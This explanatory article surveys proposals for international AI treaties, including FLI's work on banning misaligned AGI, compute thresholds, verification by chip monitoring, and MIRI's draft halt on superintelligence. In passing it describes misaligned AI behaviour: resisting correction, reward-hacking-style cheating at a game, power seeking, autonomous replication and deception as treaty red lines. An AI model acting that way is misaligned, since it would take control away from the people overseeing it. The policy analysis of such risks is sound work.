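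By October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China or India. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three were still missing. More than seven years after the first request, a treaty with mostly general duties was not yet binding on anyone, and a global version would have to bring in more countries with less in common.

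### Starting from a compute threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites the framework convention chapter, proposes a much narrower treaty. It would set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power used in training above which developers would come under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development, but only if the risks were found to be unacceptable.

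This design avoids the worst problem of a framework convention, because the most important duty is specific from the start. It could also work with fewer members, since few countries host data centres large enough for the biggest training runs. Governments might accept a conditional pause more readily than an immediate one, because they could sign without giving up anything right away.

Applying the condition would raise the same difficulties. The institutes would need to agree on what risk is unacceptable, and some of them would answer to governments that want their own companies to win. Members would also have to keep lowering the threshold as training grew more efficient, so they would need a body that could change the rules without a new treaty, much like the COP that Villalobos and Maas propose.

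The two designs can be combined, since a compute threshold could be one of the specific duties in a hybrid convention or the subject of its first protocol. The choice is mostly about which to negotiate first. If the main worry is that a few developers will lose control of advanced AI, the narrow treaty seems the better place to start, because a wide convention gives governments many more subjects to disagree about before anyone has to limit a training run. But countries without leading AI companies would get little from a treaty that only restrained those companies. To win their support, negotiators would probably need to offer the commitments on access and shared benefits that a framework convention can include.

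## How did the work move from research to advocacy for a global agreement?

In July 2024, while Villalobos and Maas were still working on the framework convention chapter, FLI announced a $15,000 grant to Villalobos for research on a more drastic idea, a treaty that would ban misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was still based at LawAI, and FLI had not yet hired him.

### A treaty against misaligned AGI

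AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though lawyers have no agreed definition. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can be harmless, as when a simple program cheats at a video game. The fear is that a misaligned AGI would be capable enough to resist correction.

FLI's *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) sets out three steps for the project. Villalobos would first compare existing laws that prohibit technologies or activities that may pose an existential risk, such as nuclear weapons and greenhouse gas emissions above a cap. He would then identify where existing law might fail to deal with AGI, and finally recommend how a treaty could fix those gaps.

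No paper from the project seems to have appeared, so his conclusions are unknown. But his two examples suggest some of the difficulties, because in both cases countries that would have had to give up a lot stayed out or left. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Kyoto Protocol capped the emissions of richer countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

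An AGI ban would share this weakness, and compliance would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can recognise a warhead, and governments can estimate emissions from fuel use, but nobody has a reliable test for misalignment. If the treaty banned only misaligned AGI, a developer could claim its system was aligned, and other countries would struggle to prove otherwise before the system did any harm.

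The treaty could instead ban all AGI until a developer had shown that its system was aligned. This would work more like a licence and seems the better design, because the developer would carry the burden of proof. States would still have to agree on what counts as proof. The project summary leaves the choice open, since its last line refers to a treaty that prohibits "(misaligned) AGI".

### The book with Maas and Winter

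Villalobos is also the lead author of a book that compares several international legal regimes to draw "general principles of law" for governing AI. His Oxford profile still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026, and no title or publisher is publicly known. It is almost certainly the forthcoming work by Villalobos, Maas and Winter that FLI cites.

Christoph Winter directs LawAI and is an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge. According to LawAI's *Prof Christoph Winter*, he was a legal adviser to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. His recent publications cover compute thresholds and the legal definition of a "frontier model", both of which matter in drafting a ban.

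One possible meaning of "general principles of law" here comes from the Statute of the International Court of Justice, where the phrase refers to a source of international law alongside treaties and custom. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the court relied on general principles when it held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A lawyer might apply that rule to a government that knew a company was running a dangerous AI system and did nothing. Such principles could bind states that never join an AI treaty.

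The phrase could also refer more loosely to features that successful treaties share, such as inspections or funding for poorer members. This seems more likely, because the profile's term for the principles, "building blocks", is also FLI's term for the parts of a future agreement.

Either way, the book would meet a need that Villalobos and Maas had identified themselves. In the framework convention chapter, they complained that many proposals for AI institutions relied on light analogies and risked copying unsuitable models, a problem that a careful comparison of regimes would help address. Until the book comes out, outsiders cannot check the part of FLI's scheme that rests on it.

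### Seven building blocks

At FLI, Villalobos combines research with advocacy. FLI's *Policy and Research* lists "Promoting a Global AI Agreement" among its projects and describes FLI's work at the UN, where the organisation calls for a new international agency to govern AI. Villalobos is a contact for the project's website, the global governance hub.

FLI's *Global Governance of AI*, an early version of the hub, divides an international regime into seven building blocks. It credits the list to comparative research, most notably the forthcoming book, the 2023 review and the 2024 discussion paper by Cass-Beggs and others. It does not trace each block to a particular work, so the last column of this table is only a comparison.

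| Building block | Purpose | Closest idea in the earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Ban practices such as autonomous replication, power seeking and help with weapons | Enforcement of restrictions; the chapter's prohibitions |
| Safety standards | Turn voluntary principles into technical requirements for developers | Coordination of policy and regulation |
| Technical cooperation | Share research, build capacity and develop tools for verification | Scientific consensus-building; joint research |
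| Emergency response | Coordinate governments when AI causes a cross-border crisis | Stabilisation and emergency response |
| Benefit sharing | Spread the gains from AI more widely | Distribution of benefits and access |
| Compliance mechanisms | Verify and enforce the rules | Enforcement; the chapter's verification and trade incentives |
| Institutional arrangements | Create one or more bodies to run the regime | All seven institutional models |

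The review sorted institutions by function. On the hub, institutions are only one of seven parts of an agreement. This arrangement is more useful to a diplomat deciding what a treaty should contain. Political consensus-building no longer has its own category, perhaps because FLI treats agreement among states as the aim of the whole project.

FLI also grades existing initiatives on each block as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient, and gives reasons for the two higher grades. In the early version, it found no initiative that covered emergency response or compliance mechanisms. Its compliance grade was a little harsh, since members of the Council of Europe's AI convention will have to report on how they apply it, although nobody will inspect their AI developers. FLI campaigns for a new regime, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the current one, but most of its criticism is fair. The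 UN has since set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, but neither can enforce anything.

By early July 2026, FLI had relaunched the hub with a newsletter and the AI Treaty Builder, an interactive tool for assembling the components of an international agreement (FLI, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, 2026). Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *AI Global Governance Insights*, lists Villalobos's colleague Ima Bello as the author. It is unclear whether Villalobos helped make the Treaty Builder.

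A tool like this can show a government how many options it has. But users may treat the components as independent, for example by choosing benefit sharing without any compliance checks.

### What Villalobos has signed and what FLI demands

Villalobos seems to have published little under his own name about the global agreement since he joined FLI, and there is no record of a talk or interview in which he argues for it. His closest publication is a paper on benefit sharing with 18 co-authors, including Bello. FLI lists it among papers featuring its staff and fellows, separately from those it produces itself.

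*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to the opportunities and gains of AI "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building countries' capacity to use it, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. The last pillar limits the other two, so a country could receive help with medical or agricultural AI without getting a model that helps to make weapons. This limit is hard to apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which can do both. Villalobos is one of 19 authors, and it is impossible to tell which ideas were his.

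FLI's own demands are much blunter. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to that September's speeches on AI at the UN General Assembly by calling on every country to license AI companies. Companies would have to guarantee that their systems were safe and controllable before developing them and again before releasing them. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. He said countries should shut out of their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. It is not publicly known whether Villalobos helped to write these demands.

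Aguirre addressed them to individual governments, and none of them requires a treaty. This may be the more realistic route while the largest powers are unwilling to negotiate, since a country can bar a product from its own market without anyone else's consent. It would work best for a large market such as the EU. A small country that banned a leading model would mostly deprive its own citizens of it unless it acted with others, which would require some kind of agreement.

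### Can anyone verify an AI treaty?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a verification problem that arose under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation.

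The paper argues that AI has no such test, and that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Chips are easier to monitor than behaviour. FLI's hub presents hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are verification tools built into computing equipment, as a promising way to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers simpler measures and rates two as strong fits for domestic regulation: cloud companies could record how customers use their computers and verify who those customers are.

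Countries could coordinate such rules without a treaty. The paper's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and pressures countries that don't meet them. A similar body for AI might be running years before a treaty took effect, but it would depend entirely on national regulators.

Hardware records can show how much computing power a developer used, and perhaps what kind of work the chips did. They provide little evidence of deception or power seeking, which are among the red lines on FLI's hub. A treaty verifiable with today's methods would therefore have to limit the size of training runs or the number of chips, even though this would restrict some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

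### Would the leading states join?

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. As long as that remains American policy, a global agreement would leave out the country with the leading AI companies. Kelly (2025) had already argued in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the 2025 plan made AGI more likely to emerge before its developers were ready to contain it.

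China's position is harder to judge. Its action plan of July 2025 supported international cooperation through the UN, and its government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at the same time. Supporting an organisation is a much smaller commitment than accepting foreign inspectors or a cap on training, and it is unclear whether China would agree to either.

Other governments were more willing. According to Aguirre, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring, the day before Trump's speech, that people must keep control of AI. Among international lawyers, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from technology executives required urgent legal efforts. The executives had also shifted their positions somewhat. Anthropic wanted the option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI's chief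 executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with the power to slow it.

Supporters of an agreement often point to earlier successes. Robinson and Üzümcü note in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has already governed risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which is probably the best precedent for a prohibition with inspections. The United States and Russia both joined that ban, but by then neither saw chemical weapons as the key to future power, which is how many officials now see AI.

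Benefit sharing answers only part of this objection. On the hub, FLI argues that countries behind the frontier will probably participate only if they get a share of the gains. But GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that redistributing the resources needed to develop AI could slow progress at the frontier and might jeopardise leading states' geopolitical goals. Sharing access to finished systems may be easier, though it requires safeguards against misuse. Sharing profits would give recipients the most freedom, but it would be hard to arrange and might leave them with no say in how AI develops.

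In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly because of a security weakness. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models everywhere until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode gave countries that depend on American AI a stronger reason to want guaranteed access in a treaty, but also more reason to doubt that the guarantee would hold in a crisis.

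Compliance mechanisms address a different worry, that a rival will cheat. Good verification could make a limit acceptable to the United States and China if both already wanted one. It would not persuade a government that expects to win the race and thinks winning is worth the danger. Such a government might change its mind if it saw stronger evidence that it could lose control of its own systems, but neither benefit sharing nor inspections can provide that evidence.

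### A stricter draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants states to stop the AI race outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. The draft has fifteen articles and provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force against countries that threaten the ban.

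Under this design, inspectors would count chips and measure computation, so they would not have to decide whether a system was aligned, which is the hardest question in Villalobos's prohibition project. The design also puts the two most important countries at the centre, whereas a broad convention might gain many members without including either.

The drawback is that the treaty is much more intrusive and depends completely on the consent of those two governments. The case for it also rests on a very strong premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A government that thinks the risk is 5% might support safety standards, inspections and emergency plans, but it would probably not threaten another country with force over a data centre. FLI's building blocks are easier for such a government to accept,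 and they offer something to countries that will never train a frontier model.

The stricter approach also needs lawyers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with its authors' admission that they are "not well-versed in international law". Villalobos's grant was meant to fund work on the legal side.

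One legal question is what happens when a country leaves an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) covers withdrawal as well as objectives, and it cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. Building a battleship took years, so other navies had time to respond. A country that left an AI treaty might still have its chips and researchers, and could restart a large training run within months. A longer notice period would help, as would keeping the chips at monitored sites, where other members would quickly see if a government took them back.
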